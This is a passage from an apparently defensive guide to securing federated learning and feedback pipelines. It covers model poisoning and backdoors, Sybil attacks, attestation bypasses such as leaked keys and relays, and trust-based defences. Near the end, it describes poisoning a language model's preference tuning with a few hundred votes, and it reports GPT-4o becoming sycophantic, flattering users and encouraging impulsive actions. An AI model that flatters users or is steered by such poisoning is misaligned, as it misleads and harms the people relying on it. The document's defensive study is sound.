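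In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker even more information, including every honest update before it had to send its own. With one to four malicious clients out of 20, they broke 13 defences. They attribute this to the distance between malicious and honest updates. Robust rules work best against large deviations, so an attacker can evade them with smaller ones. Briefly retraining the model on clean data to remove backdoors works best against small deviations, because those leave only a weak backdoor.

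They therefore combined the two. After aggregation, the server retrains the model on a small clean dataset. In one test, this dataset contained 2,000 images, or 4% of the training data. Three versions of this combination withstood every attack they tried. This is encouraging, but the same team designed the attacks and the defence, and someone else may find an attack that neither part stops. The developer also has to obtain the clean data.

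### Deciding what an attack refutes

The developer should repeat attacks like these on the actual system, with its real number of clients per round and for as long as training will last. The simulated attacker should know the rule and adapt to each new version of the model. The report should give the accuracy of the version the developer would release, the success rate of any backdoor, and the largest number of bad clients in any round. A judge needs that last figure to tell whether the theorem applied.

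When an attack succeeds, the judge should first check whether the experiment met the theorem's assumptions, including the limit on bad clients. If it didn't, the theorem doesn't cover the attack, and the developer needs evidence that the real system meets those assumptions. For example, an attack with 24 bad clients out of 50 doesn't refute a guarantee that holds for up to 5, but it makes it more important to show that the real system will have no more than 5.

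Next, the judge should check whether the software computed the rule that the theorem describes. HIDRA defeated servers that applied the rule to chunks, so it shows a flaw only in that implementation. The case can't cite the theorem until the developer runs the original rule or finds a proof that covers the chunked one.

If the assumptions held and the software was correct, the judge should compare the harm with what the theorem limits. Small hidden shifts can stay within that limit in every round and still ruin the model, so a theorem about one round can't be used as evidence of the finished model's accuracy. PoisonedFL shows the same thing wherever the number of bad clients stayed within the limit on bad clients. The developer has to narrow the claim to single rounds or support the wider claim with other evidence.

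A theorem about average loss does not rule out a backdoor in rare inputs, even if every assumption holds. Such a backdoor therefore refutes an assurance case only if the case cited the theorem as protection against backdoors.

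## Limiting the attacker's share of clients

The trimmed mean's guarantee covers a round of 50 phones only if at most 5 of them are bad. The developer can't ensure that if one person can pretend to be thousands of phones. Security researchers call each false identity a *Sybil*. If enrolment is free, an attacker can write a script that enrols 2,000,000 simulated phones alongside the 2,000,000 real ones. On average, half the clients in a round are then bad, and an aggregation rule that uses only the clients' updates can't give a guarantee when that many are bad.

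*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that an attacker can't practically be stopped from posing as many members of a large network unless a trusted authority checks identities. The paper considered networks whose members know each other only through messages. Members can test newcomers, for example by making them solve a computational puzzle within a time limit. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member, so an attacker with 1,000 times that member's computing power can pass as 1,000 members. If newcomers take the test at different times, the attacker can use the same computer to present any number of identities one after another. Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't help either, because if each newcomer needs ten members to vouch for it, an attacker with ten accepted identities can vouch for as many more as it likes.

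In federated learning, the server can act as the authority or rely on someone else's checks. Douceur warned that designers often rely on others' checks without noticing. For example, a system that treats each internet address as one participant relies on the organisations that allocate addresses. He pointed out that a planned change to internet addressing would undermine such systems.

### What each control limits

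| Control | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and vetting | How many organisations one attacker can pose as | A genuine member that turns malicious or loses control of its systems |
| Accounts | Very little, unless each account needs something scarce, such as a phone number | Attackers who buy phone numbers in bulk |
| Payment or stake | How many identities a given budget buys | Rich attackers, and those who get their deposits back |
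| One identity per attested device | How many identities one physical phone supports | False data on genuine phones |
| Rate limits | How often one identity can take part | Attackers with many identities |
| Random selection | The attacker's ability to gather its clients in one round | Rounds that contain too many bad clients by chance |

Vetting is the strongest of these controls where it is practical. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate Sybils completely. It adds that someone has to check, usually by hand, that each applicant doesn't already have an identity, and has to revoke lost or stolen identities. A consortium of ten hospitals can do this, but a phone app's developer can't do it for two million users. Few of those users would pay a deposit to help train a scam filter, so the developer has to rely mainly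 on the last three controls in the table.

### Training runs open to strangers

Some recent projects train language models on computers that volunteers connect over the internet. Most early ones accepted only approved contributors. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model whose contributors needed no approval. In each round, contributors trained for 20 minutes on data assigned to them, and a validator chose at most 20 of their updates to combine by averaging. The mean per round was 24.4 active contributors and 16.9 chosen updates. Among other checks, the validator tested whether an update helped more on the data assigned to its contributor than on other data, which tends to expose anyone who copies another's work.

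This is close to the kind of test that Douceur analysed, because each identity has to do its own training in the same 20 minutes. The project expected each contributor to have at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips, so extra identities were expensive. But nine identities would have been a majority in an average round, and a rich attacker might have been able to afford them. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants from identifiers on a blockchain. They call this a minimum because identifiers can change hands, but one participant could also have held several, so the true number could be lower.

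In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report controlling admission more closely when they trained Pluralis-8B, a smaller model, on 330 contributed machines over 40 days. A component called the Authorizer verifies each newcomer's software package, assigns the machine to one part of the model and limits how fast newcomers can join. Contributors can't work on the first or last part of the model, which the operator runs. The researchers say the joining limit is meant to keep training stable, but it would also slow an attacker trying to add many Sybils.

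A software check is weak unless hardware backs it, because a machine's owner can change the software after passing the check. Both runs produced working models, so no attack ruined them, but that doesn't show how well they would withstand a determined attacker.

### How a phone proves what it is

*Attestation* is a signed statement, rooted in hardware, about which device and software is communicating. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*, servers had no reliable way to tell whether a phone kept a key in secure hardware until Android 7.0 introduced key attestation. It works as follows:

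1. The server sends the phone a fresh random number, so that the phone can't reuse an old statement.
2. The phone's secure hardware creates a private key, which never leaves the hardware, and a matching public key.
3. The hardware signs a certificate for the public key. The certificate records the random number, where the private key is stored and whether the phone started up with approved system software.
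4. The phone sends this certificate together with a chain of others. Each certificate in the chain confirms the next, starting from a root certificate that belongs to Google.
5. The server checks every signature, compares the root with its own trusted copy and looks up each certificate on Google's list of revoked ones.
6. The server compares the recorded properties with what it requires. It might reject a key stored in ordinary memory, for example.
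7. The phone signs later messages with the private key, and the server checks those signatures with the public key.

Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells developers to run the attestation checks on a separate server, because a compromised phone could falsify the result of checks run on it.

With this procedure, one phone can create many keys, each with a valid certificate. A developer who wants one identity per phone therefore also needs a way to recognise phones that have already enrolled, but keeping a record of them can conflict with privacy.

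Google's Gboard keyboard used attestation without keeping a record of individual phones. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), phones sent an attestation token with each request to protect against botnets, large groups of machines controlled by one attacker. The server verified the token with an internal service similar to Play Integrity, which Google offers to app developers. The token contained no device identifier, and the server discarded it before combining updates. Google also limited how often each device took part. A server that can't recognise a returning phone would have to rely on the phone's own software to keep count, so the limit would be only as reliable as the attestation.

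Attestation provides evidence about the device and its software, but not about whether the data is true. Suppose an attacker buys a phone, installs the genuine scam filter, sends the phone a thousand scams from another number and marks them all as legitimate. The phone passes every check, and the genuine software computes a harmful update. Attestation still helps, because an attacker who has to run the genuine software can't send crafted updates, which were far more effective than bad data in the word-prediction experiment.

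### How attestation has failed

Some manufacturers have failed to protect the keys that their phones use to sign certificates. As A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains, anyone with a copy of such a key can produce statements that look authentic to a server that doesn't check for revoked keys. According to Android Developers, Google usually revokes a leaked key within several days of discovering the leak. Revocation can take longer, partly because Google considers how many phones it would affect. Newer phones obtain their attestation keys remotely instead of at the factory, which prevents this kind of leak and lets Google revoke a single phone's key. Phones that launch with Android 16 support only the remote method.

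Google also introduced a new root certificate in 2026. Since 10 April, phones that get their keys remotely have used only the new root. According to Bayton, a website about managing Android devices, a server without the new root now rejects most modern Android phones. Those rejections would disrupt training and raise the attacker's share. Suppose the example system's server rejects 80% of honest phones for this reason. An attacker with 2,000 identities based on a leaked factory key keeps them all, and its share rises from 0.1% to 0.5%.

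The server's own software can also be at fault. A speaker at the 2025 Black Hat security conference described a flaw in Google's open-source library for reading attestation certificates. According to the abstract in Thinkst's *Breaking Chains* (2025), the research began with a company's defence against bots, which the speaker got past. The flaw let a key in ordinary memory pass as a hardware-backed one, according to Conference Intel's summary of the talk, also titled *Breaking Chains*. After a fix, bot traffic in one real system reportedly fell from 30% to 2%, but a developer should confirm that figure with the speaker before citing it in an assurance case. The developer should also test the server with deliberately invalid certificates, because sound hardware doesn't help if the server accepts false statements.

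An attacker can sometimes pass the server's check without defeating any security mechanism. Le Guevel (2026) demonstrated a relay, in which a tampered phone forwards the server's request to a clean phone and returns the clean phone's genuine certificates. If the server can recognise phones it has already enrolled, the attacker still needs one clean phone per identity. Otherwise, one clean phone could serve many tampered ones.

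Hospitals and volunteers who contribute servers use different hardware, which has a different weakness. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from Intel server processors. With such a key, an attacker can sign false attestations for any computer. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside what their products are meant to resist. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer whose company relies on this technology, adds that an update can't fix the processors already in use.

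Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a server is in a secure data centre, or accepting only specific processors in known secure locations. Either measure brings back some of the vetting that open enrolment avoids.

TEE.fail also matters for developers who run the aggregation rule in protected hardware. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's design for this and excludes physical attacks from the threat model, partly because they require great sophistication. TEE.fail weakens that reason, although an attacker would still have to get into the data centre.

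### When an approved client is malicious

Even an identity check that works perfectly can leave a model exposed to poisoning. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) trained a model to predict which patients would die in hospital. They divided records of 546,028 real admissions among ten simulated hospitals and added up to 15 Sybils. Their identity gate accepted updates only from hospitals that a trusted authority had approved.

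The table gives the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died as higher-risk than a random patient who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In every attack shown, the bad clients trained on real records with the outcomes reversed. A dash marks a combination the team did not test.

| Attack | Averaging, no gate | Median, no gate | Gate and averaging | Gate and median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
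| 5 Sybils join the 10 hospitals | 0.741 | 0.883 | 0.872 | – |
| 10 Sybils join the 10 hospitals | 0.250 | 0.186 | 0.873 | – |
| The largest approved hospital is malicious | – | – | 0.746 | 0.894 |
| The two largest approved hospitals are malicious | – | – | 0.411 | 0.893 |

The median failed once Sybils made up half the clients, whereas the gate rejected all 15,785 updates that Sybils submitted across the experiments. But the gate could not stop attacks by approved hospitals. The 0.746 for one malicious hospital is an average of three runs, two of which scored above 0.87 while the third fell to 0.48.

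An attack from a large hospital does more damage because weighted averaging gives that hospital more influence. In one run, the largest hospital was a tenth of the clients but had 19% of the weight because it held 105,576 admissions. A consortium that uses a weighted average should therefore limit each member's weight as well as check its identity. The gate followed by the median withstood both attacks by approved hospitals, but reversing labels is a crude attack, and a skilled insider might use a more effective one.

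The gate also depends on the authority, since an attacker who deceives or corrupts it can obtain a valid credential. Tertulino and colleagues record approvals and a short digital fingerprint of each update on a blockchain, while the hospitals send the updates directly to the server. The team estimates that recording the fingerprints would cost about $28 per ten-hospital round on Ethereum's main network and $0.14 on a network built on top of it. Their security proof assumes that the server follows the rules. A consortium that trusts its server to do so could instead keep an ordinary list of approved members, losing only the public record.

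### From the share of phones to the share of a round

A limit on the number of bad phones enrolled becomes a limit on each round only through random selection. If a fraction *p* of the enrolled phones is bad, the chance that exactly *k* of the 50 selected phones are bad is

C(50, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* phones from 50. For *k* = 6 and *p* = 1%, this is 15,890,700 × 0.01⁶ × 0.99⁴⁴, or 1.02 in 100,000. Adding the chances of 7 or more bad phones brings the total to 1.09 in 100,000, which is the 1 in 92,000 mentioned earlier. The table repeats the calculation for other shares and for a year of 10,000 rounds.

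| Bad phones among the 2,000,000 | Average number in a round | Chance of 6 or more in one round | Expected rounds a year with 6 or more | Chance of at least one such round in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 1.5 in 100 billion | Almost none | 1 in 6.5 million |
| 1% | 0.5 | 1.1 in 100,000 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 2% | 1 | 4.8 in 10,000 | 4.8 | 99% |
| 3% | 1.5 | 3.7 in 1,000 | 37 | Almost certain |
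| 10% | 5 | 38% | 3,800 | Almost certain |

A rule that tolerates 10% bad clients in a round therefore doesn't protect a system in which 10% of all phones are bad. To keep the chance of even one bad round in a year below 1%, the developer has to keep the attacker's share below about 0.65% of phones, or 13,000.

Larger rounds make chance clusters rarer. If the server selected 500 phones per round and set the rule to tolerate 50 bad ones, an attacker with 3% of phones would have less than one chance in 100 million of exceeding the limit at any point in a year. The server would need more computing power, and each phone would take part ten times as often.

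These figures assume that the server is equally likely to select any enrolled phone. In practice, it may select only from the phones that are available. Suppose honest phones are available 10% of the time and the attacker's phones are always available. An attacker with 1% of enrolled phones then has 9.2% of the available phones, and about 31% of rounds contain 6 or more bad phones.

A rate limit reduces this advantage. Without one, the attacker's 20,000 phones would take about 46,000 of the year's 500,000 places. Limiting each phone to one round a year would reduce that to at most 20,000 places, or 4%. That is still too many for the guarantee, and the attacker could use them all in the same week. It would be safer to draw the 50 phones from everyone enrolled and wait for them to become available, though rounds would take longer.

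### What 20,000 identities cost

An attacker needs about 20,000 identities to control 1% of the phones. The prices below are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, and a developer should replace them with current market prices.

| What enrolment requires | Assumed cost | Cost of 20,000 identities |
|---|---|---|
| An account with a new phone number | $0.10 per account | $2,000 |
| The same account and an attested phone that the server can recognise later | $0.10 per account and $50 per second-hand phone | $1,002,000 |
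| The same account and an attested phone that the server can't recognise later | $0.10 per account and $50 each for 100 phones, with each phone enrolled 200 times | $7,000 |

Attestation makes the attack about 500 times as expensive if the server can recognise returning phones, but only 3.5 times if it can't. The attacker in the last row exploits a weakness of tests taken at different times, which Douceur identified. A leaked signing key could cut the cost back to about $2,000 until the server rejects that key.

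The million-dollar estimate leaves out the cost of running the phones and the money from reselling them. It also applies only to an attacker who has to buy phones. Someone who already controls other people's phones through a malicious app pays nothing extra for them, and attestation helps only if the server's checks detect the tampering.

The developer also has to compare an attacker's cost with the possible gain. The example claim allows for 2,000 bad phones, which would cost about $100,000. A fraud gang that expected to earn more than that from scams that get past the filter could afford them, so the price alone doesn't justify the limit. The developer could raise the limit to 13,000 phones, which would cost about $650,000, and still expect fewer than one year in a hundred to contain a round with too many bad phones. But it would have to repeat its attack tests at the higher share, because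 a backdoor can succeed even when every round stays within the limit.

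## Using trusted data and client reputation

The aggregation rules described so far judge each client's update by comparing it with the others, so they fail once most clients in a round are malicious. A server can avoid this by comparing updates with something the attacker doesn't control. One option is a *root dataset*, a small dataset that the server collects itself and treats as clean. Another is a client's *reputation*, a score based on its behaviour in earlier rounds.

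### How FLTrust scores an update

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, proposed the best-known method that uses a root dataset. Each round works as follows:

1. The selected clients train the current model and return their updates as usual.
2. The server trains its own copy on the root dataset, which gives it an update to compare with theirs.
3. The server scores each client by the cosine of the angle between the client's update and its own. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.
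4. The server sets negative scores to 0, which drops those clients from the round.
5. It stretches or shrinks each remaining update to the length of its own.
6. It averages the rescaled updates, weighting each by its score.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's own update is (5, 0). Two honest clients and three malicious ones take part.

| Client | Update | Length | Score | Rescaled update |
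|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | (4, 3) | 5 | 0.8 | (4, 3) |
| Honest B | (3, −4) | 5 | 0.6 | (3, −4) |
| Malicious C | (−30, 40) | 50 | −0.6, set to 0 | Dropped |
| Malicious D | (−30, 40) | 50 | −0.6, set to 0 | Dropped |
| Malicious E | (30, 40) | 50 | 0.6 | (3, 4) |

The weighted sum is (6.8, 2.4) and the scores add up to 2, so the combined update is (3.4, 1.2). The mean of the honest updates is (3.5, −0.5), whereas a plain average of all five updates would be (−4.6, 23.8).

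FLTrust needs each of these steps. When Cao and colleagues kept negative scores, a digit classifier misread 28% of images even without an attack. When they left out the rescaling, an attack with greatly enlarged updates raised the error to 94%. FLTrust also has to leave the server's own update out of the average. When the team included it with a score of 1, an attack designed against FLTrust raised the error from 7% to 94%.

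### Why it can survive a dishonest majority

Every update in the average has the same length as the server's update and points less than 90° away from it. The combined update therefore can't be longer than the server's or point against it. A developer can state this in an assurance case without assuming any limit on the share of clients that are malicious.

The attacker can still shift parameters that the server's update gives no information about, such as the second one here. If all three malicious clients had sent (30, 40), the combined update would have been (3.25, 2.25). The first parameter would have moved almost as it would under the honest clients' updates, but the second would have moved far in the wrong direction. In the scam filter, the same could happen with an odd phrase that appears in no root message, which leaves room for a backdoor.

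Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the trained model can be from the best possible one, for any number of malicious clients. The proof assumes that the root data and every client's data come from the same distribution, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Data on phones doesn't meet the first condition, and neural networks generally don't meet the second. The limit is also loose for large models because it grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, and quadrupling the root dataset only roughly halves the limit.

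### Small and biased root datasets

In most of the FLTrust experiments, 20 of 100 clients were malicious and the root dataset had 100 examples. A digit classifier trained on those examples alone had a 21% error rate, but FLTrust reduced this to 5%, so most of the learning came from the clients. The worst attack raised FLTrust's error to 6%, compared with 23% for the trimmed mean and 90% for the coordinate-wise median. FLTrust withstood the attack designed against it when 40% to 60% of clients were malicious, depending on the dataset.

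These root datasets were random samples of the clients' own clean data, which a real developer usually can't obtain. The team therefore also tested root datasets with too many examples from one of the ten classes. The table gives error rates in per cent, where 90% is no better than guessing. Each "worst" column shows the error rate under the most damaging of five attacks.

| Root examples from one class | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, worst | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, worst | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, worst |
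|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 5 | 6 | 11 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| 40% | 6 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 18 | 27 |
| 60% | 8 | 13 | 15 | 90 | 21 | 68 |
| 80% | 11 | 90 | 16 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Moderate bias in the root dataset did little harm. But on Fashion-MNIST, a root dataset with 60% of its examples from one class produced a usable model only when there was no attack. Good accuracy without an attack is therefore weak evidence that a root dataset is adequate.

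A developer who first trains a model centrally can set aside some of the training data as a root dataset. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) set aside 1,000 drawings for a model that recognises sketches. FLTrust, which uses the root dataset, cut a backdoor's success rate from 21.9% to 1.8% when three of ten clients were malicious, and from 31.3% to 4.0% when five were. When all ten were malicious, the rate fell only from 54.7% to 50.2%.

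FLTrust never dropped a client in these runs. Honest clients' scores averaged between 0.38 and 0.43, and malicious clients' between 0.16 and 0.29, so the attackers lost only part of their influence. With five malicious clients, the backdoor was still growing slowly when training stopped after 50 rounds. The attackers only trained on bad data and did not try to raise their scores.

### Attacks that earn a high score

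Cosine similarity reduces a whole update to one number, so a harmful update can have the same score as an honest one. *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* (2023) presents Faker, an attack that searches for such updates and adapts to FLTrust, Krum or norm clipping. In *Poisoning with A Pill* (2024), FLTrust dropped the updates from several existing attacks because they were more than 90° from the server's. After the researchers modified the attacks, the malicious updates were often at least as close to the server's as honest ones, and FLTrust gave them more weight. Xie and colleagues also broke FLTrust and seven other defences with PoisonedFL, which pushes the model in the same direction every round.

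Flawed tests can make such defences look better than they are. *When Does Trust Help?* (Tusar and Sazid, 2026) criticises earlier work for using root datasets that overlapped with clients' data, relying on a single run, or telling the defence what the attacker's trigger was. In their own evaluation, from October 2026, Tusar and Sazid kept the root dataset separate and repeated every test six times. Ten clients trained a model to detect attacks in network traffic, and the malicious ones taught it to pass any traffic in which certain features had been raised by a fixed amount. The table shows how often the backdoor worked, as a percentage, on one of their three datasets. RepGuard, their own method, compares the clients' models with the server's on the root data instead of comparing updates.

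| Test | Plain averaging | FLTrust | RepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak trigger (size 0.5) | 40 | 23 | 10 |
| Medium trigger (size 1), one malicious client | 84 | 67 | 49 |
| Medium trigger, four malicious clients | 99 | 100 | 64 |
| Medium trigger, very different client data | 100 | 86 | 48 |
| Strong trigger (size 5) | 95 | 93 | 97 |

Neither defence stopped a strong trigger on this dataset, although FLTrust cut a strong backdoor's success rate from almost 100% to 59% on another. Results also varied widely between runs. On the other dataset, RepGuard appeared to have a significant advantage over FLTrust after three runs, but this disappeared after six.

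Tusar and Sazid also tested an attacker who knew about RepGuard and tried to keep the model's behaviour on clean data normal. This attacker succeeded 39% of the time, against 40% for an ordinary one. That is encouraging, but they say their attacker is weaker than the newest attacks. When they gave RepGuard the trigger, the backdoor's success rate fell from 49% to 12%. A judge should therefore ask whether the defence was given the trigger in any test the developer cites.

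### Trying out each update

A server can also test each update on a copy of the model instead of comparing directions. *Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Bant that does this. The server measures how much each client's update reduces the loss on a small trial dataset, then gives each client a share of the weight in proportion to the reduction. It averages this share with the client's weight from the previous round.

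Suppose three clients start with equal weights, and their updates change the loss by −0.03, −0.01 and +0.02. Their shares are 75%, 25% and 0%, so their new weights are 54%, 29% and 17%. The server ignores the third client's update this round because it raised the loss, but the client keeps its 17% weight for the next round.

This memory protects honest clients that send an occasional bad update, but Molodtsov and colleagues acknowledge that it also lets malicious clients keep weight during an attack. Ignoring updates that raise the loss on clean trial data reduces this problem, but a backdoored update that slightly lowers that loss would pass with all the weight its sender had built up. The experiments covered only untargeted attacks.

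Bant did well against those attacks. Five hospitals trained a model to detect an irregular heartbeat, and the server used 100 recordings from a public dataset as trial data. The score combines the detection rate for sick patients with the rate of correct results for healthy ones, and a perfect score is 1. Without an attack, Bant and FLTrust both scored about 0.95. When 40% of clients used small hidden shifts, Bant scored 0.947 and FLTrust 0.017. When 80% sent updates that opposed the honest average, Bant scored 0.946 and FLTrust 0.061.

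On CIFAR-10, Bant reached 86.4% accuracy without an attack, compared with 90.2% for ordinary training. Under each of seven attacks, its accuracy was at least 72.5%, while FLTrust's was no better than chance under four of them. FLTrust also reached only 76.7% without an attack, whereas in tests by Cao and colleagues it came within two points of plain averaging. The settings in this comparison may therefore have put FLTrust at a disadvantage.

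Bant's theory requires only one honest client in each round, but it also assumes that the clients' data resembles the trial data. In the experiments, 100 trial examples were enough for Bant but not for a variant that searches for the best combination of weights.

### Similarity, reputation and removal

A server without clean data can look for signs of coordination among clients. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, assume that Sybils working towards one goal send updates that are more alike than those of honest clients. Their method, FoolsGold, adds up each client's updates over past rounds, compares the totals in pairs, and gives less weight to clients whose totals point in similar directions.

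The paper shows why a few Sybils can be enough to poison a model. Ten honest clients each held images of a single digit, and the attacker's clients held 1s labelled as 7s. With one attacking client, the model misclassified 36% of 1s as 7s. With two, it misclassified 96%, because they outweighed the only honest client that had any 1s. FoolsGold needs no estimate of the number of attackers, but for each class, at least one honest client must have examples. The server must also see individual updates, as it must for FLTrust.

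Attackers can avoid looking alike. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, tested FoolsGold with 10% of clients malicious and each attacker training on different data. A simple backdoor worked 86.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 under FoolsGold, compared with 58.2% under plain averaging. When the attackers sent greatly enlarged updates in one round, the backdoor worked every time under FoolsGold. FoolsGold compares only the directions of updates, not their sizes, and Fung and colleagues had left enlarged updates to other defences.

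Some systems go further and remove clients they classify as malicious. FLDetector, the consistency check that PoisonedFL defeated, detected 20% of malicious clients in the same benchmark, and 60% of the clients it flagged were honest. At those rates, a server with ten malicious clients would remove two of them along with three honest ones. Dao and colleagues concluded that such removals harmed the model.

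An attacker can also earn a good reputation before attacking. Suppose a server multiplies each client's score by 0.9 after every round and adds 0.1 if the client behaved well. A client that has behaved well for a long time has a score close to 1. If it then sends only poisoned updates, its score stays above 0.5 for six rounds, even if the server detects every one. One round was enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. The server could cut scores faster, but honest clients would then lose their influence after one unlucky batch of data.

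If the server bans an attacker, the attacker can return under a new identity unless enrolment controls prevent it. A generous starting score lets the returning attacker influence the model again, while a score of zero gives honest newcomers no influence. Phones in the example system take part so rarely that almost every one is a newcomer. Comparing the histories of every pair of the 2,000,000 phones would also take about 2 trillion comparisons. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) identifies the growth in comparisons as clients are added, and the memory needed to store the models, as limits on FoolsGold.

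Reputation works much better for a consortium of hospitals than for the phones, because the hospitals take part in every round and can't easily return under another name. For the phones, the developer should rely on a root dataset, which doesn't require a history of each client.

### Honest clients that score badly

Suppose 45 of the 50 phones in a round belong to users who receive scams in the main language, and FLTrust gives each of these phones a trust score of 0.8. The other five receive scams in a second language that is rare in the root dataset, and each scores 0.2. These five are 10% of the phones but get only 2.7% of the weight. If their updates were more than 90° from the server's, these phones would get no weight.

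FoolsGold can penalise honest clients whose updates are similar. If one wave of scams reaches thousands of phones, for example, the phones may send updates so alike that the server treats them as Sybils.

Tusar and Sazid rebuilt another defence, P4P, from its published description, and the resulting model matched plain averaging or did worse. They attribute this to the exclusion of honest clients with unusual data, and blame missing details in the description rather than the original method. Careless labelling can also lower a client's score. A Bant co-author says in MBZUAI's *The search for an antidote to Byzantine attacks* (2026) that the method can find poorly labelled data, so a developer shouldn't treat a low score as proof of malice.

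Reducing a minority's weight also makes that minority easier to attack. In the sketch experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis, the server used plain averaging and malicious clients labelled circles as donuts. Three clients that held 64% of the circles made the model misread 12.6% of them, while five that held 21% had no measurable effect. If a defence gives honest second-language phones little weight, an attacker needs fewer phones to outweigh them on messages in that language.

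### Checking a root dataset

A judge can ask the developer of the example system for the following evidence.

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Who collected the messages and labelled them? | Names, dates and sources, with no unchecked user reports |
| How many are there, and whom do they represent? | Counts for each bank and language, next to estimates for all users |
| Who can alter them? | A list of people and programs with write access, and a record of changes |
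| How does the developer refresh them? | A schedule, and a check of new messages by someone who didn't collect them |
| Which honest groups score low? | Average scores by bank, language and country on phones known to be honest |

Staff are a convenient source of trusted data, but they may not be typical users. Cao and colleagues give the example of Google asking employees to type with Gboard. Collecting messages from users instead raises Dao and colleagues' objection that clean data on the server contradict the privacy federated learning promises. Using public datasets, or paying volunteers to share their messages, would avoid most of that conflict.

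The size of the trusted dataset matters most for small groups. If 1% of scams imitate a certain bank, a random sample of 100 scams has a 37% chance of containing none of them. The developer should therefore set a minimum number of examples for each bank and language. The developer should then repeat the attack tests, because adding many examples of one kind can create the bias that weakened FLTrust.

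A small root dataset is also easy to corrupt. If only five root messages concern one bank, an insider who relabels them decides what the server treats as correct for that bank. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if the root dataset is poisoned.

Refreshing the dataset automatically from user reports would give outsiders the same opportunity. In the earlier example, an attacker supplied 71% of one week's reports about a small bank. A root dataset drawn from those reports would contain mostly false labels for that bank, and the server would give honest phones lower scores for disagreeing with those labels. But if the developer never refreshes the dataset, it will lack new kinds of scam, and phones that have encountered them will gradually score lower.

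The developer can watch for this on the volunteers' phones. If their average score drops from 0.8 to 0.5 over a year, the root dataset is probably out of date. If volunteers who use one language always score far below the rest, the developer should add root messages in that language, or record in the assurance case that the filter may learn too little from those users.

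## Limiting what user feedback and field data can teach the model

The scam filter's second part is a classifier that the developer retrains every week on its own servers. Clients send no model updates for this classifier, so the developer has none to clip or compare. Attackers can still supply training examples, so protection depends on limiting how many they supply and how much those examples can change the classifier.

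### How feedback becomes training data

In the example system, each report becomes one training example. The message text is the input, and the user's mark, "scam" or "genuine", is the label. A scammer with two phones can choose both the text and its label by sending a message from one phone and reporting it as genuine from the other.

Chatbot users have slightly less control because the model writes the answers, though users can often write a prompt that produces the answer they want. They rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers use these ratings for *preference tuning*, which makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely.

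Attackers have exploited feedback for years, as they did with Tay. Before that, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues had shown that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make a spam filter useless. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large campaigns against Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate. Attackers also report legitimate content as abusive to hurt a competitor or take revenge.

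User feedback can do harm even without an attacker. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

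The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small live trial liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. The company finished the release on Friday 25 April and recognised the problem by Sunday. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

A cap on ratings per user would probably not have prevented this, because many honest users preferred agreeable answers. The live trial was also a weak check, since it relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the training. A developer therefore has to limit the total weight of feedback as well as each user's share of it.

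### What a few hundred votes can do

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only write prompts and rate answers. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give either a true statement or a false one depending on the result, then votes for the false one when it appears. The attacker uses a coin flip because preference tuning changes a model most when both answers are about equally likely. If the model always gave the false answer on request, rewarding it would teach very little.

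The team simulated the resulting feedback log and used it to tune Zephyr-7B, a small open model. In the main tests, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned and the rest were ordinary feedback. After tuning, the model either chose between a true and a false statement or answered an open question. The table gives the percentage of poisoned answers.

| What the attacker taught | Forced choice, before | Forced choice, after | Open question, after |
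|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal called a wag exists | 5 | 65 | No shift |
| False financial news | 34 | 80.7 | No shift |
| Insecure program code | Not given | 53 | 60 |

The false news training hardly changed the model's general ability. Its score on a short test of knowledge and reasoning rose by 2%. When the team varied the amounts of data, the effect on false news became statistically significant at about 100 poisoned examples. It remained strong, at 73%, when 10,000 ordinary examples diluted the poisoned ones a hundredfold.

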